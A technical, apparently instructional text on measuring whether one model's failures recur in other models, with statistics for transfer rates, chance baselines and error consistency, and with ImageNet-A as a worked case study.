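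Six of the programs never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99% of the tests. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with fewer than 130 expected if they had failed independently, and eight failed together on two of the tests. A program written in California failed all 323 of the tests that one Virginia program failed, although it failed fewer than one in a thousand tests overall. The Virginia program failed only 35% of the tests that the California program failed. A transfer rate can therefore depend heavily on which model the tester treats as the source.

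About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different result because computers round numbers. That mistake made two or more of the programs fail together on only eight tests. So models can have the same fault and still fail on mostly different inputs.

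The experiment involved one small program and mostly inexperienced programmers. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated it with AI systems in place of the students. The study used five coding tools, 23 underlying models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the screening. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Among pairs in which both programs had some failures, 65% of pairs from the same tool failed on exactly the same tests, compared with 55% of pairs from different tools, so using a different tool helped only a little.

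Most of these failures came from one geometrical error. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Some other failures came from an ambiguous specification, which would count as a bad test in transfer analysis. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) had already concluded that minor differences in the conditions under which people write software would do little to prevent the faults that cause shared failures.

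### How alike today's language models are

The largest body of evidence on errors shared by models from different companies comes from language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. These figures measure same-error transfer but don't show how often a second model fails.

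Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 2 percentage points in the smaller set and 7 in the larger one. In the larger set, sharing a base architecture added another 8 points. Accuracy had a separate effect. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors more often than two average models did, by about 13 points in the smaller set and 5 in the larger one. Wrong answer keys may explain some of this effect, because they make up a larger share of a more accurate model's recorded mistakes.

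Models from different companies can also be closely related. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had publicly described a connection. A tester who used both for comparison would in practice have had only one independent model.

More recent models still make the same mistakes as one another. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models from a dozen developers. When models failed on a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure may not be comparable with Kim and colleagues' figure for pairs, because the failing models agree easily on questions that only one or two models miss. Only five questions were missed by all 15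 models, and the researchers' notes suggest that at least three were doubtful tests. One depended on a document that the models didn't have, one was ambiguous, and one concerned a point on which legal scholars disagree.

Manrique and colleagues also grouped the models by how often they gave the same answer, and found that the groups reflected ability rather than developer. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. This pattern is partly a result of the measure, because two models that are usually right will usually agree. To find out whether models are independent, a tester has to look at their errors separately from their correct answers.

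*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* does this by splitting the rate of shared error into two parts. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

Pr(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one kind of classifier attached to the models, and from 0.42 to 0.35 with another. Shared errors hardly changed, falling from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims with the first kind and rising slightly with the second. The correlation accounts for only about half of the shared error, and some of the models available only for cross-family pairs were less accurate. Shared-error rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a tester will learn more by measuring how often two particular models share errors than by checking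 which families they belong to.

### When the majority is wrong

The answer that most comparison models give can be wrong, although it is a tempting substitute for the truth, particularly when labels are expensive. Nikolaou proved that a consensus is wrong only where at least half of its members are wrong, so it is wrong on at most twice as many inputs as its average member. Even where half or more are wrong, the consensus may be right, because with three or more categories the wrong votes may be split among several answers and the right one may still get the most. Many models can therefore make a reliable group only if their weaknesses differ enough that no majority shares one.

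Adding models does not help on inputs that most of the pool gets wrong. Eckhardt and Lee considered inputs on which 60% of programs fail. On these, a majority vote among three programs is wrong about 65% of the time, and a vote among 21 is wrong about 83% of the time. At the extreme, every model gives the same wrong answer, and the votes look the same as when every model is right. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) calls the probability of such a unanimous error the shared-error floor.

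Judging models by how well they match the consensus can also favour the wrong ones. Suppose that in a two-category task the consensus is wrong on 5% of inputs. Model A is wrong on 6%, including all of those, so it disagrees with the consensus on only 1% of inputs. Model B is wrong on 4%, none of which the consensus gets wrong, so it disagrees on 9%. Model A looks far better by this measure, but it makes more mistakes. It would also be less useful for comparison, because most of its mistakes repeat the group's. The tester should keep using the checked labels to decide which answers are right, and use the models only to find out how common a failure is.

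### Putting a set together

Five retrained copies are enough to sort the clear cases. Suppose a failure counts as recurrent when at least four of the five copies also fail. If each copy has a 90% chance of failing on an input, the failure will count as recurrent 92% of the time. If the chance is 10%, it will count less than 0.1% of the time. At 50%, it will count 19% of the time, so inputs that two or three copies fail on should be tested on more copies.

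After the first few copies, a different kind of model is more useful than another copy. *Odds Law* (2026) calculates that a group of any size with correlated errors is never worth more than a fixed number of independent voters. A reasonable set for an image classifier would be five copies with new seeds, three models with other architectures trained on the same data, and three trained on other data. Three of each kind are better than one because a single model has its own quirks. The tester should report the results for each kind separately, since a total such as "seven of eleven failed" doesn't show which kinds of model share the failure.

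Before using the set, the tester should look for near-copies. Nikolaou groups models that disagree on about 5% of inputs or fewer and gives each group one vote. That threshold is too loose for accurate classifiers, because two models that are each right 98% of the time can't disagree on more than 4% of inputs, even if they have no errors in common. A better measure is the ratio of observed joint failures to the number expected if the models failed independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* uses a similar ratio. The tester can calculate it on ordinary labelled inputs and compare it with the ratio for two reseeded copies of the source model. A supposedly independent model adds little if its failures overlap with the source model's as much as a reseeded copy's do.

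The comparison models should also be about as good at the task as the source model. A much weaker model will fail on many of the inputs for unrelated reasons. If a much stronger model gets them right, the inputs are solvable, but the source model's weakness may still be common among models of similar ability. The tester should therefore compare error rates on ordinary inputs, category by category, since two classifiers with the same overall accuracy may be good at different things. The tester must not choose models by how they do on the failing inputs, because that would decide the result in advance.

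Kim and colleagues' results suggest that the most accurate models also make the most similar errors. A small model trained from scratch on separate data may be more independent but less accurate. Such a model is usually still worth including, provided the tester compares its transfer rate with its own baseline error and doesn't count each of its failures as a vote for a real fault.

Some models must stay out of the search for failing inputs. Suppose a generator makes 1,000 valid images, each with p(x) = 0.2, and the tester keeps those that both the source model and model A misclassify. About 40 will remain. Model A's transfer rate on them is 100% by construction, while a fresh model B will fail on about eight, or 20%. The same problem arises if someone uses a model to tune the generator, screen the images or suggest label corrections. It is safest to set aside the comparison models before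 the search begins and run them once at the end. If the tester adjusts the search after seeing their results, the next round needs new comparison models.

For many tasks, every competent model has learned from much the same public text and images. The tester can still keep the later stages of training separate by adapting different pretrained models on different halves of the task data. For a small image task, it may also be practical to train a modest network from scratch, or to use an older method that needs no pretraining. If such a model does much better than chance on the failures the pretrained models share, pretraining may have caused them. If it fails too, the tester learns little, because the model may be too weak for the task.

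Evidence that doesn't come from a model is more useful here than another model. Someone found the errors in the satellite catalogue by reading its definitions of the status codes instead of relying on a comparison of two calculations. A biopsy can provide such evidence for a skin lesion, and running a program can provide it for a claim about the program's output. Where no such evidence exists, the tester should state the limit in the verdict, for instance that the failure recurs "among models pretrained on public web images", and leave open whether a model with a different background would make the same mistake.

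## Measuring transfer and allowing for chance

After choosing the comparison models, the tester can count how many of the source model's failures they share. Some shared failures will be coincidences, because every model makes mistakes of its own. An invented example shows how to allow for these coincidences. A source model classifies 5,000 checked photographs into ten categories and gets 400 wrong. A comparison model also gets 400 of the 5,000 wrong, so its baseline error is 8%. The two models share 120 failures.

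### The transfer rate and its interval

The tester first finalizes the failing set, the exact list of inputs to count, and saves it before running any comparison model. Dropping awkward images after seeing the results could raise or lower the rate. The tester then runs the comparison model on every input and records the category it chooses, not just whether it was right, because later steps use the category.

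If the failing set has n inputs and the comparison model gets m of them wrong, the transfer rate is

T = m / n = 120 / 400 = 30%.

Another 400 failing inputs from the same source would give a slightly different rate. A simple way to get a 95% interval is to add two failures and two successes to the counts, which gives q = (m + 2) / (n + 4), and then take q ± 1.96 √(q(1 − q) / (n + 4)). Here the interval is about 26% to 35%. With only 20 failing inputs and 6 shared failures, the rate would still be 30%, but the interval would run from 14% to 52%.

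This interval accounts for chance in which inputs the tester had. Retraining the comparison model with a new seed would also change the rate. Jordan found that errors on different images are nearly independent from one run to the next, and if that holds here, the standard deviation from reseeding is at most 2.3 percentage points. The tester can check this by training several copies with different seeds and reporting the range.

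### Subtracting the baseline

If the two models' failures had nothing to do with each other, the comparison model would fail on 8% of the 400 inputs, or 32. It failed on 120, so the excess is 88 inputs. As a rate, the excess is

T − b = 30% − 8% = 22 percentage points,

where b is the baseline error. To get an interval for the excess, the tester can use the bootstrap: draw 5,000 photographs at random from the original 5,000, allowing repeats, recalculate both rates, and do this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results runs from about 18 to 26 points.

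The baseline has to come from inputs like the failing ones. Suppose half of the 5,000 photographs show animals and half show vehicles, and the comparison model's error is 14% on animals and 2% on vehicles. The overall error is still 8%. But if 300 of the 400 failing inputs are animals, the tester should expect 42 + 2 = 44 shared failures by chance, not the 32 that the overall rate gives. Similarly, failing images from a generator need a baseline from other images by that generator.

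Subtraction slightly understates the overlap. Suppose that a share s of the failing inputs always defeat the comparison model too, and that it fails on the rest at its usual rate. Then T = s + (1 − s)b, which gives

s = (T − b) / (1 − b) = 0.22 / 0.92 = 24%.

Under this model, about 96 of the 120 shared failures have something in common and 24 are coincidences. Subtraction gives 88 and 32 because it allows for coincidences on all 400 inputs, including those that would have failed anyway. The two methods differ more when the comparison model is weak. With a baseline of 40% and a transfer rate of 55%, subtraction gives 15 percentage points and the formula gives 25%. Neither method identifies which of the 120 photographs are coincidences.

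### Inputs that someone has altered

When the failing inputs are altered versions of ordinary images, the tester should count only those for which the comparison model classifies the original correctly. If the model already labeled the original photograph of a cat "dog", its failure on the altered version isn't evidence that the alteration had any effect.

Suppose the 400 failing inputs are altered photographs, and the comparison model gets 32 of the originals wrong. It also gets the altered versions of 30 of those wrong. Leaving out all 32 reduces the transfer rate from 120 out of 400 (30%) to 90 out of 368 (24%). The tester shouldn't then subtract the 8% baseline, because the exclusion has already removed those errors. The right baseline is the rate at which random changes of the same size make the comparison model fail on the remaining 368 originals.

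Researchers often apply this rule to all their models at once. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) used 100 ImageNet photographs that all five of its models classified correctly, and *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) used 5,000 images that every model in the experiment recognised. A common set makes the models' rates directly comparable but leaves out the harder images. If five models each misclassify a different 8% of the originals, the tester loses 40% of the set. The usual metric also doesn't exclude misclassified originals. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a benchmark, measures the share of altered images that the second model misclassifies, so anyone reusing such figures should check how the researchers chose the images.

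### Any wrong answer, or the same one

The transfer rate so far counts any wrong answer from the comparison model. Same-error transfer counts only the cases where that model gives the same wrong answer as the source model. If this happens on 84 of the 120 shared failures, the same-error rate is 21% of the 400 cases in the failing set, or 70% of the shared failures, so the tester should always state the denominator.

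*Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) notes that many studies of transfer count any misclassification, regardless of which category the model chose. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* reported both the second model's accuracy on the altered images (lower accuracy means more transfer) and a "matching rate", the share of images to which that model gave the attacker's intended label.

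Same-error transfer needs its own allowance for chance. With ten categories, each item has nine wrong answers, so two models that choose among them at random will give the same wrong answer on about one in nine shared failures, or about 13 of the 120. If the number of options varies between questions, the tester averages 1 / (options − 1) over the questions, as Kim and colleagues did for one of their datasets.

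However, models rarely spread their wrong answers evenly. Suppose both models, when they get a cat wrong, answer "dog" 60% of the time and spread the other 40% evenly over eight categories. They will then agree on 0.6² + 8 × 0.05² = 38% of the cats that both get wrong, even if nothing about the individual photographs makes them agree. Agreement above 38% suggests that particular photographs mislead both models in the same way, while a rate of 38% shows only that both tend to confuse cats with dogs, which may itself be a fault.

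### Chance-corrected agreement

Some studies report a single number for how far two models' errors coincide. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, called it error consistency and calculated it with Cohen's kappa (κ), a measure of agreement that statisticians had long used for human raters. It needs the results on the whole test set, which for the worked example are:

| | Comparison model right | Comparison model wrong | Total |
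|---|---|---|---|
| Source model right | 4,320 | 280 | 4,600 |
| Source model wrong | 280 | 120 | 400 |
| Total | 4,600 | 400 | 5,000 |

The models are both right or both wrong on 4,440 photographs, so the observed agreement is 0.888. Two unrelated models that are each right 92% of the time would both be right on 0.92² of the photographs and both wrong on 0.08², which gives an expected agreement of 0.853. Kappa is the excess as a share of the largest excess possible:

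κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.888 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853) = 0.24.

A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means the models are right and wrong on exactly the same inputs. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of distorted images, found values between 0.15 and 0.45 when it compared models with people. Geirhos and colleagues tested networks and people on three sets of unusual images, such as line drawings and silhouettes. The networks agreed with one another more than people did, but on two of the sets they agreed with people at close to chance level.

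The 0.24 matches the value of s above because κ and s are based on the same model. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, proved that when two classifiers are equally accurate, κ is the probability that one copies the other's result instead of producing its own. κ applies this model to successes as well as failures.

κ is harder to interpret when the models' accuracies differ. Suppose the comparison model is right only 70% of the time and misclassifies every photograph that the source model misclassifies. The transfer rate is 100%, but κ is only 0.34, the highest value possible for accuracies of 92% and 70%. Klein and colleagues also showed that κ is 0 whenever one model is always right or always wrong. The source model is always wrong on the 400 failing inputs, so κ calculated on those inputs alone would be 0 for any comparison model that got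 at least one right. The tester therefore needs to calculate κ on the unselected test set.

Estimating kappa precisely also takes a lot of data. In Klein and colleagues' simulations, the 95% interval still spanned about 0.2 with 400 inputs. They also found that many published differences between vision models were too small to be reliable. The worked example has 5,000 photographs, which gives an interval of about 0.20 to 0.28.

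Error consistency treats two different wrong answers as agreement. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) proposed a version that counts them as disagreement and can also use the probabilities that models assign to each answer. If we use only the chosen answers, the observed agreement in the example falls to (4,320 + 84) / 5,000 = 0.881, the expected agreement becomes 0.92² + 0.08² / 9 = 0.847, and the result is 0.22. This is close to the original error consistency of 0.24 because both models give the same wrong answer in most of their shared failures.

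### Judging a single input

The transfer rate describes the set, but the tester may also want to know whether one particular photograph reveals a fault. If five comparison models are independent draws, at least four of them will fail on an input with probability

5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵,

where p is p(x). This is the calculation behind the four-out-of-five rule for retrained copies. It gives 0.92 when p(x) = 0.9 and 0.0005 when p(x) = 0.1, so four or more failures are about 2,000 times as likely on the first sort of input. If one in ten failing inputs has p(x) = 0.9 and the rest have 0.1, the odds start at 9 to 1 against a high p(x) and end at about 220 to 1 in favour.

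In practice, p(x) can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and five models are too few to estimate it precisely. By the interval formula above, four failures out of five are compatible with a p(x) anywhere from about 0.36 to 0.97.

The odds also depend heavily on whether the models fail independently. Suppose there is a 60% chance that all five models share one outcome, perhaps because they inherited it from the same pretrained base, and a 40% chance that each succeeds or fails independently. The probability that at least four fail is then 0.91 when p(x) = 0.9 and 0.06 when p(x) = 0.1. The ratio of these probabilities drops from about 2,000 to 15, and the final odds are less than 2 to 1 in favour of a high p(x).

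A common shorthand for this loss is the effective number of models. If k models' errors have the same variance v and every pair has correlation r, their average has variance v(1 + (k − 1)r) / k. The average of N independent models has variance v / N. Setting the two equal gives

N = k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Five models with a correlation of 0.6 therefore count as 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5, independent models. This fits the example, where one model's failure favours the higher p(x) by 9 to 1, five correlated failures favour it by 15 to 1, and two independent failures favour it by 81 to 1.

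Researchers have measured similar losses in practice. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine counted as about 2.2 independent models. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. At that correlation, no number of models could count as more than 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6, independent ones. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 language models to check labels for online shopping data, and they counted as about 2.6 independent judges. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families.

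The effective number is only a rough guide, partly because it replaces all the pairwise correlations with their average. Suppose four of five models are exact copies and the fifth is unrelated. Six of the ten pairs have a correlation of 1 and four have 0, so the average is 0.6 and the formula gives 1.5. The tester actually has two independent models, and would do better to drop three of the copies. Kohli checked for this problem with a second method, which doesn't assume equal correlations and divides the number of models by the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix. It also gave 2.2, although the correlations between individual pairs ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. For the four copies and the unrelated model, the second method gives 1.25, even further from two.

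How many independent votes a group of models is worth also depends on what the models are for. Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested the same 32 models on three language tasks in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*. The models counted as about 2 independent votes when measured by right and wrong answers. They were worth 2.3 to 3.8 people when measured by how closely their votes matched the spread of human opinion, and 4.2 to 6.5 when measured by the variety of their errors.

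A more basic difficulty is that r, measured across a test set, partly reflects inputs that are hard for every model, which are the inputs the check is meant to find. Kohli tried to separate out this effect by shuffling each model's errors among sentence pairs on which people disagreed to a similar extent. The correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06, so difficulty for people explains little of it. But sentences that are clear to people and hard for machines would still add to the 0.39, and testers want to find these sentences. Using the full correlation in the formula therefore discounts the evidence too much.

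The right discount depends on which pool of models p(x) describes. Five reseeded copies of one model are independent draws from the pool of such copies, so each counts in full as evidence about p(x) for that pool. But together they may provide little more evidence than a single copy would about models trained in other ways.

### How the choice of inputs distorts the rate

The source model fails on 100% of the failing set because the tester chose only inputs that it got wrong. Comparing the comparison model's 30% with this figure is misleading, because almost any model would look very different from the source. The fair reference is the failure rate of a copy of the source model retrained with a new seed, because the tester did not use that copy to choose the inputs.

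In *Beat the AI* (2020), people wrote questions about short passages, and the researchers kept only those that a particular model answered wrongly, so that model scored 0% on them. When the researchers retrained three such models with the same data and new seeds, the copies gave exactly the expected answer to between 11% and 20% of the questions. So up to a fifth of the failures were quirks of one run. The copies may have done slightly better than this, because the scoring required an exact match, which even people achieved only about 60% of the time.

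On ordinary test sets, a retrained copy usually avoids more of the failures. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) examines the finding that two networks trained with different seeds disagree on about as many inputs as each gets wrong. If both have an error of 8%, they disagree on about 8% of inputs. They disagree on every input that only one of them gets wrong, so such inputs make up at most about 8% of the test set, or 4% for each network. Both networks get the other 4% or more wrong, so the copy repeats at least about half of the original's errors.

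If the retrained copy in the worked example fails on 240 of the 400 inputs (60%), its excess over the baseline is 52 points, compared with 22 for the comparison model. The comparison model therefore shares about 42% of the failures that survive retraining, which is much more informative than comparing 30% with 100%.

Selecting questions that the source model gets wrong also affects related models. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used each of 18 language models in turn to filter out easy test questions, and ranked all 18 on what remained. Almost every model fell several places when the filter was a separately trained version of the same pretrained model. Filtering with stronger models also left more questions on which human annotators disagreed. A high transfer rate to a model with the same pretrained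 base may therefore reflect the selection, so the tester should also check unrelated models.

One model's failure on an input doesn't show that the input is hard for models in general, even if researchers carefully selected the input for that failure. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes legal questions that researchers filtered until Claude Haiku 4.5 could do no better than chance when it saw only the answer options. GPT-5.6 still got 51.5% of them right from the options alone.

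Some testers keep only confident failures, where the source model gave its wrong answer a high probability. Dunn and colleagues did this so that nobody could blame low transfer on inputs that had barely crossed the decision boundary. This is sensible, but it changes the transfer rate. In the worked example, suppose the source model was confident on 150 of its 400 failures, and the comparison model fails on 66 of those and 54 of the rest. The rate is 44% for the confident failures and 22% for the others, so the tester could report 44% for confident failures or 30% for all failures with the same two models. The tester should set the confidence threshold in advance and apply it to the retrained copy's results as well.

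Dunn and colleagues used the same rule for both kinds of test they compared, which makes the comparison fairer. Two adversarially trained models failed on 44% and 47% of the tests that used small pixel changes to fool an ordinary network, and on 73% and 76% of the tests from Dunn and colleagues' generator. However, Dunn and colleagues didn't report baseline error rates on the unaltered starting images, which would show how much of the gap comes from the images themselves.

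### Why one direction is not enough

As with Knight and Leveson's programs, a transfer rate can change a lot when the two models swap roles. If the comparison model had made 1,000 errors instead of 400, with the same 120 in common, the rate from source to comparison would still be 30%, but the rate in the other direction would be 12%. To separate how widely a model's failing inputs transfer from how easily the other model fails, the tester needs a table that uses every model as both source and comparison.

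*Search-Based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues, 2026) includes such a table. The Danish Technological Institute builds robots that refurbish laptops and use vision models to find the screws. The researchers tested three of these models, one trained only on black screws, another on screws and objects that are not screws, and the third on a set that also included screw fixtures. A search program made small, local colour changes to photographs to make one model fail, and the researchers ran the changed photographs on all three. The figures in brackets are for changes found by random search.

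| Source model | Failure rate of black-screw model | Failure rate of mixed-object model | Failure rate of fixture model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-screw | 42.9% (24.3%) | 16.6% (6.9%) | 0.8% (0.1%) |
| Mixed-object | 29.8% (16.0%) | 37.3% (11.8%) | 2.4% (0.2%) |
| Fixture | 18.4% (13.2%) | 8.3% (4.4%) | 15.2% (0.7%) |

Changes made for the mixed-object model caused the black-screw model to fail 29.8% of the time, but only 16.6% of failures transferred in the other direction. Almost none transferred to the fixture model (0.8% and 2.4%). A tester who compared against only the fixture model would have concluded that the other two models' failures were nearly all quirks, even though those two models share many of them.

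These percentages cover every changed photograph, including those that didn't fool the source model, so they are not transfer rates as defined above. This is also why the source models' own rates are well below 100%. The black-screw model failed more often on changes made for the fixture model (18.4%) than the fixture model did itself (15.2%).

The random search gives a rough baseline. Subtracting it leaves 13.8 points of transfer from the mixed-object model to the black-screw model and 9.7 points in the other direction. The gap between the two directions shrinks from 13.2 points to 4.1, so most of it came from the black-screw model being more prone to failure in general. This baseline is probably too high. If the changes had been purely random, the choice of source model would hardly matter, yet the black-screw model's failure rate on them varied from 13.2% to 24.3% depending on the source.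 The study may have kept the random changes that affected the source model most.

The table is also based on only 25 photographs, each with up to 400 changed versions per source model. Treating these as 10,000 separate cases would put the margin of error for the 29.8% at about one percentage point. But versions of one photograph tend to succeed or fail together, so the formula for the effective number applies here too. If their outcomes have a correlation of 0.2, 400 versions count as about five independent cases, the whole set counts as about 124, and the margin is about eight points. To get an interval that accounts for this correlation, the tester should bootstrap whole photographs, keeping all versions of each together.

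## Reading a high transfer rate

Suppose people have checked the failing inputs, and three comparison models each fail on about 80% of them, against a baseline error of 8%. Most of these failures must come from something the models share, either in their training or in the images themselves, rather than from quirks of the source model. The remedy depends on the cause, because more photographs won't help if the labelling rules are at fault, and changing the model won't help if the photographs show too little.

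### What the models could have in common

The table lists five possible causes. It leaves out wrong labels, which the annotators should already have caught.

| Shared cause | How it could make every model fail | What to change while keeping the rest the same |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Every husky in the training photographs stands on grass | Retrain on photographs of huskies in many places |
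| Label scheme | The rules allow one label per photograph, even if it shows an ox and a barn | Accept every object shown as a right answer and score the models again |
| Architecture family | The networks all rely on fine texture more than on overall shape | Train a different kind of model on the same photographs |
| Pretraining | All the models started from one pretrained base that had learned little about huskies | Adapt a different base with the same task photographs |
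| Difficulty of the input | The husky is tiny and half hidden | Show the image to people and to much stronger models |

To separate any two of these causes, the tester changes each one in a different model. Suppose ten models all label a husky in the snow "wolf". The tester retrains the same architecture on more varied photographs, and trains a different architecture on the old ones. If only the new photographs fix the mistake, the training data caused it, and if only the new architecture does, the old architecture caused it. If either change fixes it alone, the mistake needed both the unvaried photographs and a network prone to using backgrounds, and engineers can change whichever is easier. Downloaded models usually differ in several of these ways at once, so comparing them rarely isolates the cause this clearly.

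Weaker models may misclassify an image simply because it is hard, even if a strong model classifies it correctly.

A label scheme can be at fault even when every label is true, which makes it easy to overlook. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reports that more than a fifth of ImageNet's photographs show objects from two or more of its categories. For 650 of 2,156 such photographs, most annotators chose a main object other than the labelled one. Peychev, Müller and colleagues sorted the mistakes of 962 models by cause in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024). Objects missing from the labels explained up to 60% of a model's recorded errors. One photograph shows an ox, a barn and a fence, but its only label is "ox", so a model that answers "barn" is marked wrong.

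### ImageNet-A and its dragonflies

The history of ImageNet-A is a useful test of this reasoning because researchers have had seven years to see how the original verdict held up. For *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues wanted unaltered photographs that classifiers get wrong. They chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, avoiding ones that overlap, so that any confusion between them would be a bad mistake. They collected photographs from Flickr, DuckDuckGo searches and iNaturalist, a website where people post and identify wildlife.

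To filter the photographs, the researchers had two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, classify ten crops of each one. They discarded a photograph if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the right category a probability above 15%. They also limited each type of confusion to 15 photographs, because a few, such as Persian cats labelled "lynx", were far more common than the rest. Finally, people picked out clear, correctly labelled photographs that showed a single category.

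For dragonflies, the researchers started with 81,413 photographs from iNaturalist. A "basic filter" left 8,925, and the automatic shortlist contained 1,452. People selected 80 of those, though hundreds more would have qualified.

The finished set has 7,500 photographs. DenseNet-121, a network that had played no part in the selection, got only about 2% of them right, a transfer rate of about 98%. Ordinary classifiers usually score above 90% on standard ImageNet photographs of the same categories. ResNet-152, a larger relative of the filtering networks, scored 6.1%. Adversarial training raised another network's score only from 1.3% to 2.7%. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that the photographs expose blind spots common to current convolutional networks, such as relying too much on colour and texture. For example, one network labelled a black and white dragonfly "skunk".

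These networks were all convolutional and had learned the same categories from ImageNet photographs. The experiment therefore gave strong evidence that the mistakes weren't a quirk of ResNet-50, but it couldn't distinguish the effects of the architecture, the training data and the difficulty of the photographs.

### Was it a shared weakness?

Photographs from these websites may be harder than ImageNet's even before any filtering, so the right baseline is DenseNet-121's error on unfiltered photographs from the same websites that passed the same human check. The dragonfly numbers are some evidence of how hard the unfiltered photographs are. If the basic filter removed only photographs that the ResNets got right, both networks failed on the same 11% of the downloads, so each one's error rate was at least 11%. But the filter may have removed photographs for other reasons too.

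Even a much higher baseline would not explain the result. If DenseNet-121 got half of the unfiltered photographs wrong, the shared part of the failures would still be (0.98 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 96%, under the formula that allows for coincidences. The baseline matters more for judging how often users would meet the problem. The 80 dragonflies are about 0.1% of the photographs downloaded, so the 2% score applies to a rare and carefully chosen group.

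Background clutter explains part of the failure. In *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) asked volunteers to crop each photograph to the object named in its label. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 0% to 25%, but this overstates the benefit of cropping. The photographs were selected because ResNet-50 had misclassified them, so almost any change would have produced some right answers. Networks that weren't used in the selection provide a fairer test. One of them, ResNeXt-101, improved from 5.9% to 34.8%, so cropping corrected about three in ten of its failures.

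Cropping also makes the object larger in the network's input. When Li and colleagues kept the object at roughly its original size, ResNet-50 scored 17%, which suggests that about two thirds of its gain came from removing the background and the rest from enlarging the object. In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) raised ResNet-50's score from 0.09% to 14.58% without using the object's location, by enlarging each photograph and keeping only the centre. Some of the apparent trouble recognising objects therefore came from how the photographs were framed.

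Bad tests explain only a small part of the failures. The volunteers removed only 127 of the 7,500 photographs for showing several categories or for having a labelled object that nobody could find. Li and colleagues then made a harder set from 3,286 photographs that ResNet-50 still got wrong after cropping. Two people who had practised the categories classified 600 of these and scored 79.5% and 76.7%. At least one of them was right on 92%. The best network scored 49.6% on the full set. So the networks had a weakness that people mostly lack, although they also did worse on the photographs that people found harder.

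### How the weakness faded

The best current models get nearly all of ImageNet-A right. The highest score in *MoE-ViE* (August 2026) is 93.2%. The photographs haven't changed, so they always contained enough information to classify them correctly, and the failures of 2019 came from how people built and trained classifiers at the time.

Progress on ImageNet doesn't fully explain the change. Taesiri and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with a version of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images and captions from the web. Both scored about 75% on ImageNet, but CLIP scored 71% on ImageNet-A and ResNet-50 scored 0.2%. Zooming in on the centre of the image helped every network trained on ImageNet but didn't help CLIP.

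Larger models do better. Peychev and colleagues found that 801 of their 962 models scored below 30%, and that the others seemed to do better mainly because they had more parameters. *Perception Encoder* (2025) includes scores for three sizes of SigLIP 2, an image-and-text model from Google, all trained on 10 billion images. The versions with 0.1, 0.3 and 1.1 billion parameters scored 55.0%, 84.3% and 90.5%. The two larger versions were also given sharper images, so size may not explain the whole difference.

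Size can't be the whole explanation, because a Perception Encoder model with 0.3 billion parameters scored 89.0%, while EVA, with 17.5 billion, scored 87.3%. Among models with about 0.1 billion parameters, scores ranged from 45.1% to 62.4%, depending on how their developers trained them.

*DINOv3* (2025) helps to separate the effect of pretraining from that of the label scheme. The model learned from images without labels or captions. Its developers then froze it and trained only a linear classifier on top, using ImageNet's photographs and labels. It came close to Perception Encoder's score on ImageNet-A, so ImageNet's categories and labels don't prevent a model from recognising the photographs in ImageNet-A if it has learned good enough features elsewhere.

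The original failures were still real faults rather than one model's quirks, because they appeared in one network after another. The failure probability p(x) was high among ImageNet-trained convolutional networks and is low among today's largest pretrained models. The old verdict still holds for a ResNet-50, and smaller new models retain part of the weakness. The smallest model in *MoE-ViE* classified only 68.0% of the photographs correctly. A tester should therefore include the kind of model and the date in the verdict, for instance "common among convolutional networks trained only on ImageNet, as of 2019".

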